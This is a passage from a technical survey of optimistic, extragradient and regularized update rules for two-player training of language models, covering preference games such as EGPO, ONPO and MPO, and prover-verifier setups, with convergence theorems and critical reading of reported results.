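gₜ(a) = πₜ(a)(rₜ(a) − r̄ₜ)

Extrapolating the gradient gives the optimistic rule in its usual form:

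θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

Extrapolating the rewards keeps the current probabilities and replaces rₜ(a) with 2rₜ(a) − rₜ₋₁(a). Suppose a verifier now gives one solution a score of 0.6, down from 0.8, and another 0.5, up from 0.4. The extrapolated rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the prover shifts towards the second solution while the verifier still scores the first one higher.

The difference gₜ − gₜ₋₁ depends on both players' last updates, while the difference in rewards depends only on the opponent's. Extrapolating rewards is therefore, to first order, the linearised form of competitive gradient descent. It omits the curvature term that makes optimistic gradient diverge at step sizes where plain descent still converges.

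Extrapolating the logits means sampling from a policy with logits 2θₜ − θₜ₋₁, computing the gradient there and applying it to θₜ. For a table of logits, this is exactly Popov's form of optimistic gradient, because θₜ − θₜ₋₁ is the last real step. For a network, combining the logits of two saved models does not give the logits of a model with extrapolated weights. The combined logits also have to be normalised at every token, so they do not extrapolate the probabilities of whole texts.

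The distinctions shrink with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how fast the probabilities change with the parameters. For a table of logits, the rescaling removes the factor πₜ(a), so each logit grows by ηrₜ(a), up to a constant shared by all logits. The update multiplies each probability by exp(ηrₜ(a)) and renormalises, a rule known as multiplicative weights. Extrapolating the gradient is then the same as extrapolating the reward. Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, note that natural policy gradient is the basis of PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models on rewards.

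The old and new rewards must be for the same text. For a prover, this means scoring each new solution with both the previous and current verifiers. The previous average reward on the same prompt can't replace the previous verifier's score, because it is the same for every solution and subtracting r̄ₜ removes it. A verifier can reuse saved texts. Its extrapolated gradient is twice the gradient on the prover's current texts minus the gradient on the previous ones, both at the verifier's current weights. Debaters are harder to handle, because the previous opponent would have to write new replies to each new argument.

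### Clipping, importance ratios and Adam

PPO often makes several updates on one batch of sampled texts. It weights each token by an importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the reward favours, clipping removes that token's contribution to the gradient. GRPO, a variant without a separate value network, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation.

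Extrapolating the rewards is the easiest correction to add to both algorithms. At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. On later updates, clipping depends on the sign of the extrapolated reward, as it should. In GRPO, the rewards should be extrapolated before they are normalised, so that old and new scores are on the same scale.

With extrapolated gradients, clipping limits each gradient on its own batch, but nothing limits the effect of subtracting the old gradient. The old gradient has to come from the previous batch of rollouts. Rewards stay fixed while a player reuses a batch, so successive gradients on that batch differ only because the player has moved. Their difference contains no information about the opponent and cannot cancel rotation.

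Extrapolated logits can fail where the correction matters most. Suppose the last step raised a token's log-probability by 0.25. The extrapolated sampler raises it by another 0.25, so the ratio of the stored policy's probability to the sampler's starts at about 0.78, below PPO's usual lower clipping limit of 0.8. If the token now earns a below-average reward, clipping removes its gradient, even though the stored policy has not yet reduced the token's probability.

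Adam affects all three forms in the same way when its rescaling is nearly constant. Near an equilibrium, the correction pulls towards it only if β₁ is below one third, the same limit on momentum as before.

### Matching pennies with one logit per player

Suppose the winner of each round of matching pennies scores 1 and the loser scores −1. Let x and y be the players' logits for heads, so that the first plays heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The expected reward of the player who wants a match is

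tanh(x/2) tanh(y/2)

Near x = y = 0, where both play heads half the time, this is about xy/4. Plain policy gradient therefore rotates at rate ¼ there, and the results for xy apply with η/4 in place of η. At every distance from the origin, the continuous flow conserves cosh x + cosh y, so it follows closed loops, and finite steps spiral outwards from them.

An entropy bonus of weight β adds a pull of −βp(1 − p)x to the gradient for x, which is −βx/4 near the centre. The eigenvalues of J become (β ± i)/4. This is the earlier penalised game with μ = β, slowed by a factor of four. Plain steps converge from nearby if

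η < 8β/(1 + β²)

For β = 0.01, the step-size limit is 0.08. At the best constant step size, 0.04, halving the distance takes 13,900 steps, as in that game. The optimistic rule is stable for step sizes up to about 2.3, and with η = 1 it halves the distance in about 18 steps.

These figures hold near the centre. At x = 6, where the player chooses heads 99.75 percent of the time, the factor p(1 − p) is about 100 times smaller than at the centre. The payoff gradient and the entropy pull both shrink with it, so a nearly deterministic policy recovers slowly. The natural policy gradient cancels this factor, and its updates rotate at rate 1 with damping β near the centre.

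A penalty for moving away from a reference policy damps the circling in the same way. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals minus the policy's entropy plus a term that is linear in the policy's probabilities. The linear term acts as a fixed reward for each output, so the penalty pulls the logits toward the reference logits instead of toward zero, and the damping is unchanged.

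### How far a penalty moves the equilibrium

The entropy bonus doesn't move the equilibrium of matching pennies, which already has the highest possible entropy. It does move the equilibrium if the payoff for matching on heads is raised from 1 to 3. Without the bonus, both players should then play heads one third of the time. With β = 0.1, the matching player plays heads with probability 0.346 at equilibrium, and the other player with probability 0.323. The duality gap at that point, measured without the entropy bonus, is 0.046.

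For a penalty towards a reference policy, the loss has a simple bound. At the regularized equilibrium, no alternative policy earns more reward than the current one once its own penalty is subtracted. A player who ignores the penalty and switches policy therefore gains at most β times the new policy's KL divergence from the reference. With β = 0.01, switching to a policy with a KL divergence of 20 nats (natural-log units) gains at most 0.2. The bound is useful for policies close to the reference but weak for distant ones.

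### Convergence theorems for softmax policies

*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) analysed both corrections for zero-sum games with a finite table of payoffs. The basic update multiplies the old logits by 1 − ηβ and adds η times the payoffs. The correction gives a better estimate of the opponent's next policy. It extrapolates only the payoffs, not the entropy term, which simplifies the update and the proof.

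If A is the largest payoff in absolute value, the extragradient version converges for η up to 1/(β + 2A). The optimistic version, called optimistic multiplicative weights, needs η to be at most 1/(2β + 2A) and at most 1/(4A). In both cases, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the current pair satisfies

KLₜ ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵗ KL₀

The result holds for the last iterate from any starting policy that gives every option some probability. If the players have different entropy weights, the larger weight limits the step size and the smaller one sets the convergence rate. In tests on random games with 100 options per player, the two versions performed almost identically at equal step sizes, which favours the optimistic version because it queries the payoffs half as often.

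Pattathil and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient also converges with regularization alone, without optimism, for η up to β/L², where L is the Lipschitz constant of the regularized gradient. The number of steps grows with (L/β)², compared with L/β under optimism. The table applies these results to matching pennies with β = 0.01 and natural-gradient steps.

| Update | Proven step limit | Actual limit near the equilibrium |
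|---|---|---|
| Plain | at most 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| Optimistic | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Extragradient | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The proven rate is also slower than the actual rate in this game. At η = 0.25, the bound guarantees that the optimistic update reduces the KL divergence by a factor of 1,000 in about 2,760 steps, but near the equilibrium the update takes about 92. The bound includes only the damping from entropy because it must also hold for games with too little interaction for the correction to help.

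Pattathil and colleagues also asked whether the logits converge, not just the probabilities. One common way of writing the natural gradient adds the same term to every logit at each step. This doesn't change the policy until the logits reach a limit set by the software and are clipped. In their example with two actions, clipping leaves both logits equal and the policy at 50:50, when the right answer is about 73:27. Their update drops the shared term and converges to specific logits. Subtracting the mean logit after each step would also stop the logits from drifting.

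Making β small gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game. For a duality gap of ε, Cen and colleagues set β to ε/4 divided by the sum of the logarithms of the players' numbers of options. They call the resulting number of steps nearly independent of the game's size, which is reasonable for 100 options but not for texts. For texts of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000, the logarithm is about 11,500 per player. A gap of 0.1 then requires a β of about one millionth, and the bound is millions of steps. A penalty towards a good reference model avoids such a small β and so many steps by giving up the guarantee against policies far from that model.

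All these theorems assume exact expected payoffs, and most assume a separate logit for every output. The extension by Pattathil and colleagues to fewer parameters covers a special linear case, in which all outputs outside a chosen set must share one probability. None of these theorems guarantees convergence for a network that shares weights across all texts.

### Why multiplicative weights must forget

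Without regularization, optimistic multiplicative weights still converges in zero-sum games, but no bound on its speed holds for all games of a given size. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved this with a game that has only two options per player. One player picks a row to lower the loss and the other picks a column to raise it:

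| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

With δ = 0.01, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.990 for row 1 and 0.495 for column 1. From a uniform start, the column player soon prefers column 2, which makes row 1 better for the row player. Once the row player mostly plays row 1, the column player should return to column 1, but the advantage of doing so is at most δ per step, so the return takes a number of steps proportional to 1/δ.

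During all that time, row 1 has a clear advantage, which accumulates in the row player's logit. When column 1's probability passes its equilibrium value, row 2 becomes the better choice, but the accumulated total takes on the order of 1/δ further steps to cancel. Meanwhile, the column player overshoots by a fixed amount. The duality gap is therefore still above a fixed constant after about 1/δ steps, however small δ is.

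In a simulation with δ = 0.01, Cai and colleagues found that the probability of row 1 came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, and they needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it. A policy trained on samples would do worse because it would almost never try row 2, and so would not learn that row 2 had improved. Adaptive step sizes did not remove the cycling in their tests.

Projected optimistic gradient avoids the problem because it works on the probabilities directly. Each step cuts off any push beyond a probability of 1, so the excess doesn't affect later steps. Entropy regularization has a similar effect because the factor 1 − ηβ reduces the weight of old rewards at each step. With η = β = 0.1, a reward loses about 63 percent of its weight in 100 steps, and the row player's logit in this game can't exceed about 5. The entropy bonus thus damps rotation and also limits how long outdated rewards affect the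 policy.

### Games with several turns

A debate with several rounds is a Markov game, in which the players act in a sequence of states and their actions influence which state comes next. The state here is the transcript so far. Each state has its own table of payoffs, but the entries include future rewards, so they change as both policies change.

*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) handles this by running the regularized optimistic update in every state and updating the estimated values more slowly, at rate ηβ. For a game with H turns, the paper proves last-iterate convergence for η up to 1/(8H). The number of steps needed to reach the regularized equilibrium grows as H²/β, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four turns and β = 0.1, the guarantee begins after 1,332 steps.

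For games without a fixed end, the proof needs far smaller steps. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, η must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. At β = 0.1, the error bound then takes over a trillion steps to fall by a factor of e, so the theorem establishes convergence but gives no practical step size. The theorem also requires exact values for every state, which is impossible when the states are transcripts. Cen and colleagues credit Sokota and others (2022) with showing that regularized matrix games converge linearly without optimism if the steps are smaller, which agrees with the matching-pennies calculation. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2023) extends the method to more than two players who interact in pairs.

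Regularization shifts the equilibrium, so reaching the original one requires letting β go to zero. Song, Lee and Yang (2023), in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?*, warned that this could destroy the linear rate, because the running time of such methods usually grows as 1/β. They avoided regularization by alternating between two optimistic gradient methods, a slow one that converges from anywhere and one that is fast near an equilibrium. Since the size of the region where the second method is fast is unknown, their algorithm keeps switching between the two, running each for longer every time.

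*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) obtained a linear rate while shrinking the regularization strength β. Each iteration computes the value of the current pair of policies, solves the regularized payoff table in every state exactly, and reduces β by a fixed percentage. Without regularization, this symmetric form of policy iteration can cycle. With a fixed β, it is Newton's method, which converges very fast near the solution. The solution moves as β shrinks, so the schedule lowers β slowly enough for the iterates to stay near it. The duality gap falls below ε in a number of iterations proportional to log(1/ε).

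This still requires a method that handles rotation, because rotation can arise when solving the payoff tables in each iteration. Solving each table with optimistic multiplicative weights takes time proportional to 1/β, so the total again grows roughly as 1/ε. The proven reduction in β per iteration is also small. With ten actions per player and a discount factor of 0.9, halving β takes about 4,100 iterations. Li notes that in a version based on samples, solving the tables could take more computation than the sampling.

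### Rollouts, memory and time

Extragradient needs the gradient at the trial point, and the policy gradient there is an average over texts written by the trial policies. Both models must therefore take the trial step, generate new texts, return to their saved weights and take the real step. *Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha et al., 2026) used batches of 256 prompts with eight answers per prompt, each capped at 3,072 tokens. A second batch of that size would add as many as 6.3 million generated tokens per step.

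In their timings, a step with three backward passes per batch instead of one took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary GRPO step. If other overheads are small, the backward pass therefore takes about one quarter of an ordinary step, and generating and scoring the texts takes the other three quarters. The table uses this split for two models with 7 billion trainable parameters each. It assumes 32-bit gradients and saved training weights, and 16-bit copies for models that only generate or score.

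| Update | Relative time per step | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | none |
| Optimistic, stored gradients | about 1 | 56 GB |
| Optimistic, old rewards for a prover | 1 plus a second scoring | 14 GB for the old verifier |
| Optimistic, extrapolated logits | about 1.75 | 28 GB for both old models |
| Extragradient, new rollouts | about 2 | 56 GB |
| Extragradient, rescored rollouts | about 1.25 plus a second scoring | 56 GB |

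The last row is possible when a prover faces a verifier that scores finished texts. The trial verifier rescores the first batch, and importance ratios correct for the change in the prover. Without rescoring, the second gradient would not reflect the verifier's trial step. The ratios must stay close to 1, which limits the size of the prover's trial step.

### Extrapolating updates for a single model

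Swapnil and colleagues developed PrePO to get more progress from each batch when training a single model. It takes two temporary optimizer steps on a batch and compares them to see whether each parameter's movement is steady, slowing or reversing. It extends this trend to predict where five steps would end, moves halfway there from the starting point, and takes one real step. It then discards the two temporary steps.

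On mathematics problems, PrePO reached GRPO's best score with 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer batches and in 2.1 to 3.4 times less time, across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After 400 steps, its average score over six benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.0 points higher. But for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than half of the 4.0-point gain comes from solving four more problems across two of the benchmarks, which are competitions with only 30 questions each.

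Part of the speed-up may reflect a larger effective step. All methods used the same learning rate, and for a parameter that moves at a steady rate, PrePO moves about 3.5 times as far as one ordinary step. In runs with the optimizer Muon, the movement was steady almost everywhere. The time saving also depends on rollouts being slow. In separate runs, three Qwen2.5 models learned from larger teachers with only one sampled answer per prompt. For the two larger students, PrePO roughly halved the number of steps but took more time overall.

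Extrapolation also needed a safeguard, so PrePO switches off permanently after a sharp change in the policy's entropy. Removing this rule lowered mean accuracy from 38.9 to 31.1 percent.

These results mainly show that taking temporary steps and then restoring the weights is practical in language-model training. They provide no evidence about rotation in two-player training. PrePO computes all three gradients on one batch with fixed rewards, so its prediction cannot include an opponent's response. The prediction pointed in nearly the same direction as ten real steps on that batch, but in a game the opponent would have changed by the next batch.

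### Second derivatives of an expected reward

Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment need to know how one player's gradient changes with the other's weights. The usual policy-gradient loss, as explained earlier, hides this interaction from automatic differentiation, but a developer can still estimate it from sampled rewards. Suppose the first model writes o with probability π(o), the second writes v with probability ρ(v), and the reward is R(o, v). The matrix of mixed second derivatives of the expected reward is the average of

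R(o, v) ∇log π(o) ∇log ρ(v)ᵀ

The symplectic correction multiplies this matrix by the opponent's gradient k. The result is the average of

R(o, v) (k · ∇log ρ(v)) ∇log π(o)

This is an ordinary policy gradient with modified rewards. The factor in brackets is the rate at which the opponent's next step raises the log-probability of its response v, so the correction gives more weight to responses that the opponent is about to use more often. In a zero-sum game, the correction requires no second derivatives of either network. To avoid bias, k should come from a separate batch.

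Automatic differentiation can produce the same estimate if we multiply each reward by π(o)ρ(v) divided by a frozen copy of that product. The ratio equals 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged, but its derivatives of every order have the correct average. PPO's importance ratio contains only the player's own probability, so its loss omits the interaction.

The mixed estimate is noisy because it multiplies two log-probability gradients. Each is a sum over the tokens of a text, and its variance grows roughly in proportion to the text's length, so the variance of the mixed estimate grows with the product of the two lengths. A verifier that outputs a numerical score s(o) instead of sampling a response avoids one of these sums. The mixed derivative is then the average of ∇log π(o) times the gradient of s(o) with respect to the verifier's weights.

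Consensus optimization also needs each player's own curvature, the average of

R (∇log π ∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π)

The last term is a true second derivative of the language model, so computing it requires Hessian-vector products. Finite differences avoid these but need new samples after each small shift of the weights. To first order, extrapolating the verifier's scores captures the same interaction as the symplectic term, and it requires scoring each text once more.

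## Preference games between language models

Researchers have tried extragradient and optimistic updates on language models mostly in preference games. In these games, two policies answer the same prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, picks the better answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed training a policy towards the equilibrium of this game instead of maximising a reward model's score.

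Let P(a ≻ b) be the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b. P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. Since both players have the same options and the same goal, one model can play both sides.

### Cyclic preferences

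Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and makes P(a ≻ b) a sigmoid of the difference in scores. The highest-scoring answer then does best against every opponent, so every update pushes the policy towards it.

A group of people can have preferences that no such scores describe. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Two thirds of the group then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. At the equilibrium, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. If a policy leans towards a, the better reply is c, the better reply to c is b, and the better reply to b is a again.

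The loop sum measures how cyclic the preferences among three answers are. It adds up the amounts by which P(a ≻ b), P(b ≻ c) and P(c ≻ a) exceed ½, and equals 0.5 for the group above. Even transitive preferences can produce a little rotation, because the sigmoid function is curved. For example, Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1 give a loop sum of 0.08.

If these three answers are the only options and a KL penalty of weight β holds the policy near a reference, linearising the natural-gradient update at the equilibrium gives eigenvalues β ± iω, where

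ω = |loop sum| × √(π(a)π(b)π(c))

This is the penalised game again, with damping β and rotation rate ω. For the divided group, ω is about 0.096, so a full cycle takes about 65 updates at step size 1.

### EGPO's two steps

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, applies extragradient to the regularized preference game. Let r(π) list each answer's probability of beating an answer from π. With a separate logit for every answer, one update is

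θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηr(πₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηr(π′)

where π′ is the policy with logits θ′. Plain mirror descent makes only the first of these steps and keeps θ′. The update is a one-policy version of the extragradient method that Cen and colleagues analysed for regularized matrix games.

Zhou and colleagues added a bound for noisy win probabilities. With N possible answers, noise of variance at most σ² in each estimate and η at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), the expected KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the current policy satisfies

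KL_T ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵀ KL₀ + 4σ² log(3N)/β

The noise term doesn't slow the convergence, but it can be large. A single vote per answer gives σ² = ¼, so with N = 10 and β = 0.01 the noise term is 340 nats, while a uniform starting policy is at most 2.3 nats from the equilibrium. Reducing the term to 0.1 nats takes about 3,400 votes per answer at each half-step. The step-size limit is also impractical for texts, because it shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. Cen and colleagues' limit for exact payoffs doesn't depend on that number.

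The update can't be applied directly to a neural network, which has no separate logit for each text. Zhou and colleagues therefore rewrote it as gradient steps on an online version of the loss used in identity preference optimization (IPO). For two answers y and y′, the loss is the average of

(log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]/β)²

If y and y′ come from a uniform distribution over all answers, the gradient for the logits is (4/N)(θ − θ_ref − r/β), up to a shared constant. A step of size ηβN/4 then reproduces each half of EGPO exactly. Both halves evaluate the gradient at θₜ, but the first samples the opponents' answers from πₜ and the second samples them from π′. Single votes can replace the win probabilities without biasing the gradient. Many other methods instead define the next policy as the minimiser of an inner loss, which in practice they can only approximate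 with a few gradient steps.

Uniform sampling doesn't work for text because nearly all strings are meaningless. Zhou and colleagues approximated it by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. When the policy is a table of logits, changing the sampling distribution changes the training path but not the point where the loss is zero, as long as every answer can still be sampled. The restriction to ten tokens breaks that condition, and the theorem's convergence rate no longer applies.

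### Why strong regularization removes the advantage

In simulations with exact payoffs, EGPO had its largest lead over other methods at β = 0.01, the weakest regularization in the comparison. At larger β, plain mirror descent performed about as well as EGPO. Zhou and colleagues infer that EGPO's trial and updated policies are nearly the same at those values.

In the divided group, when η is small, a mirror-descent step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − 2ηβ + η²(β² + ω²), and an EGPO step multiplies it by about 1 − 2ηβ + η²(β² − ω²). The correction therefore lowers the factor by about 2η²ω², while the damping lowers it by about 2ηβ, so the correction matters only when β is not much larger than ηω². The table uses η = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

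| β | Mirror descent: gradients to halve the distance | EGPO: gradients to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 130 | 94 |
| 0.001 | moves away | 247 |

At β = 0.1, EGPO and mirror descent make similar progress per step, so EGPO's second gradient is mostly wasted. At β = 0.001, mirror descent can still converge with a smaller step size, but at that step size it takes about 12,800 steps to halve the distance.

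### EGPO on a 2-billion-parameter model

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, as the judge, and another copy as both the reference and the starting policy. They trained a policy with each method for 10 epochs on prompts from a safety data set, picked each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference, and played them against each other. The same judge provided both the training signal and the final scores.

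The main alternatives were Nash-MD and magnetic preference optimization (MPO). *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduced Nash-MD, a mirror-descent method that trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. MPO, described below, relies on regularization.

| Method | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against this method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
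| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Mirror descent | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |

EGPO's lead over MPO is small when the two are compared directly. Under a Bradley–Terry model, their win rates against the reference imply that EGPO's best checkpoint should beat MPO's 57 percent of the time, but it won only 52.1 percent of the time. The table has no error bars, so a lead this small may be due to chance.

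The comparison with mirror descent is more informative, because that method lacks only the second step. But equal epochs may not mean equal computation. EGPO does about twice the work per prompt if its two half-steps share a batch, whereas using a separate batch for each would halve the number of real updates per epoch and make its lead more impressive. Running time is another drawback. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, left EGPO out of their language-model test because its reference code repeatedly moves optimizer states in and out of memory. They estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours.

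### ONPO and its predictor

ONPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, is an optimistic method without a penalty towards a fixed reference. It keeps a base policy with logits θ′ₜ and predicts that the next rewards will equal the last ones:

θₜ = θ′ₜ + ηrₜ₋₁

θ′ₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ + ηrₜ

Here rₜ contains each answer's win probability against πₜ, the policy with logits θₜ. This is Popov's form of optimistic gradient applied to logits.

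Zhang and colleagues state that the duality gap of the average policy after T updates is at most 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence from any policy to the starting policy. The bound for plain mirror descent is 4√D/√T. Both bounds apply to the average policy, but ONPO outputs the last policy.

The constant in the ONPO bound is also too small when D is large. For a language model, D is very large because some texts are extremely unlikely. Suppose answer a always beats answer b, but the starting policy chooses answer a with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, so D = 100. At the prescribed step size of ½, the log-odds of answer a increase by about ¼ per update. After 200 updates, the policy still almost always chooses answer b and the gap is close to 1, but the bound is 0.2. A bound proportional to D/T would fit this example.

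In the experiments, the policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and a pairwise preference model compared them in a tournament to select a winner and a loser. The closest baseline is INPO, a self-play method that uses plain mirror descent. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against fixed answers from another model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Starting model | Benchmark | INPO | ONPO |
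|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 25.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 37.0 | 36.4 |

With 805 AlpacaEval questions, sampling error in a single score is roughly 1.7 points, so the gain on Mistral is probably real. It is much less clear that the predictor produced it, because INPO penalises distance from a reference policy and ONPO doesn't. ONPO also fits both of its policies to the same batch, which applies the newest rewards twice. After three rounds, its output has received four reward updates, compared with three under mirror descent. A larger step size for INPO might have given a similar gain.

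Zhang and colleagues also tested step sizes η from about 67 to 200, far above the maximum of ½ that their theorem allows. In the divided group, optimistic steps are unstable near the equilibrium once η exceeds about 6. Real training doesn't minimise the losses exactly, so the policy moves less than η implies, but the theorem still gives no reason to expect the predictor to cancel rotation at these settings.

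Exact ONPO updates are the same as optimistic multiplicative weights updates. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that, without regularization, the method's last iterate converges linearly after an initial period if some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. Under this assumption every answer, even a meaningless string, wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, which is implausible for free text.

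Chen and colleagues also compared implementations on random games they built to be cyclic. A version of the optimistic update based on the IPO loss did best. ONPO and MPO, with 10 inner gradient steps per update, failed to converge even after an extensive search over settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that 10 inner steps were too few, but these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long as those without an inner loop. EGPO converged, but with a remaining error determined by its regularization. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat the test on a language model.

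A method described as "optimistic" may not include a correction. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies Nash self-play to image generators and calls its update optimistic mirror descent, but the formula uses only the current gradient, with no prediction.

### A test with and without optimism

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, made the cleanest comparison of training with and without optimism. Their judge compares conversations after every turn, and the optimistic version, OMPO, replaces the reward rₜ with 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁. To estimate the old reward, they score the current policy's best and worst answers against five saved answers from the previous policy. With optimism, the number of updates needed for a duality gap of order ε grows as 1/ε. Without it, their bound grows as 1/ε². Both guarantees are for averaged policies.

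In ten random gridworlds, where the program could compute all values exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates. The version without optimism needed 2,000. The language-model results were almost identical:

| Test | Base model | Without optimism | With optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversation, score out of 10 | 6.223 | 6.733 | 6.776 |
| Mathematics, average accuracy | 70.49% | 72.60% | 72.83% |

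Both versions scored 57.86 percent on the harder of the two mathematics sets. Training lasted three rounds, and the first was the same for both versions, so the optimistic update could make a difference in only two. A policy circling the divided group's equilibrium at step size 1 would cover about a thirtieth of a lap in two updates.

### Magnetic preference optimization and Nash Prox

MPO and Nash Prox damp the rotation. MPO (*Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds a pull towards a reference policy, the "magnet", to each mirror-descent step. If the pull has strength α and the step size η is at most α/L², the last iterate converges to the regularized equilibrium, and its KL distance to that equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ηα) per step.

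To reach an equilibrium of the original game, MPO periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy. Each replacement brings the policy closer, provided it has first reached the equilibrium of the regularized game. The replacements form an outer loop of proximal point steps. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof that the magnetic update equals ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with a rescaled step, so its guarantee is another case in which damping makes plain steps converge.

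Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for safety in three rounds. A separate model rated the harmfulness of its answers, and the average fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered it only to −4.18. In an ablation, keeping the magnet fixed gave clearly worse results. But a fixed magnet also limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, so the ablation doesn't show that cycling was the problem. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, and such a criterion is unlikely to produce cyclic preferences.

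Tiapkin and colleagues first analysed plain self-play policy gradient, in which a policy trains against its current self. Their convergence proof requires a minimum β, and training may be unstable below it. They therefore placed the self-play updates inside a proximal point method, where each outer step approximately solves a game with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous outer policy. Mirror Prox, a relative of extragradient, has a similar motivation but approximates each proximal step with only two updates. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that the last iterate of their combined method converges for some parameterized policies without a minimum β. Their practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous outer policy with a slowly moving average of the model's weights.

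They also tested EGPO independently on an artificial game with cyclic preferences and a neural-network policy, over 25 seeds. EGPO's two steps were not enough to stabilise training, and Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium. On Gemma-3-4B, with a separate 27-billion-parameter model as the final judge, Nash Prox won 56.3 percent of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4 percent against online DPO, a method based on the Bradley–Terry model (±1.7 points at 99.9 percent confidence). These wins don't show that Nash Prox cancelled rotation, because averaging can also reduce the effect of gradient noise.

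### Whether cancelled rotation explains the gains

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, says that the game's last iterate converges only if the updates are conservative. It also reports that a Nash-trained model beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback in 59.8 percent of comparisons on summarization. The Nash method used neither extragradient nor optimistic updates, so this result concerns the choice of game and is little evidence about the choice of update.

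These papers demonstrate cycling only in small games, such as simplified poker in Wang and colleagues' work. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with language models, MPO beat Nash-MD head to head even though Nash-MD had the higher win rate against the reference, which is one sign of non-transitive preferences. This is not a cycle, because both methods beat the reference. All the paper's comparisons between different methods fit a single ranking, with EGPO first and MPO second.

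The loop sums support the same conclusion. In Zhou and colleagues' published win rates, every loop through the reference and two trained models has a sum of at most about 0.06 in absolute value, less than the 0.08 in the Bradley–Terry example. For Tiapkin and colleagues' three trained models, the loop sum is zero to four decimal places. Online DPO also beat online IPO there with 52.8 percent of the votes, although online DPO diverged in the artificial cyclic game.

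These win rates average over many prompts, so cycles on individual prompts could cancel. Existing training data could settle this with little extra work. Eight answers to a prompt contain 56 triples, and a preference model's probabilities give a loop sum for each. The model should score each pair in both orders, because a bias towards whichever answer comes first can create false loops. If the loop sums are small, mirror descent with a well-tuned step size is the natural choice. If they are large, the policy's probabilities for those answers give ω, and comparing ηω² with β shows whether a second gradient per step is worth computing.

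## Debaters, provers and verifiers

In a preference game both players do the same job, so one model can play both sides. A prover and a verifier, or a solver and its critic, do different jobs, and each can have its own weights. This makes their games closer to the image-generator games that researchers designed the corrected updates for.

### Optimistic steps for a generator and a checker

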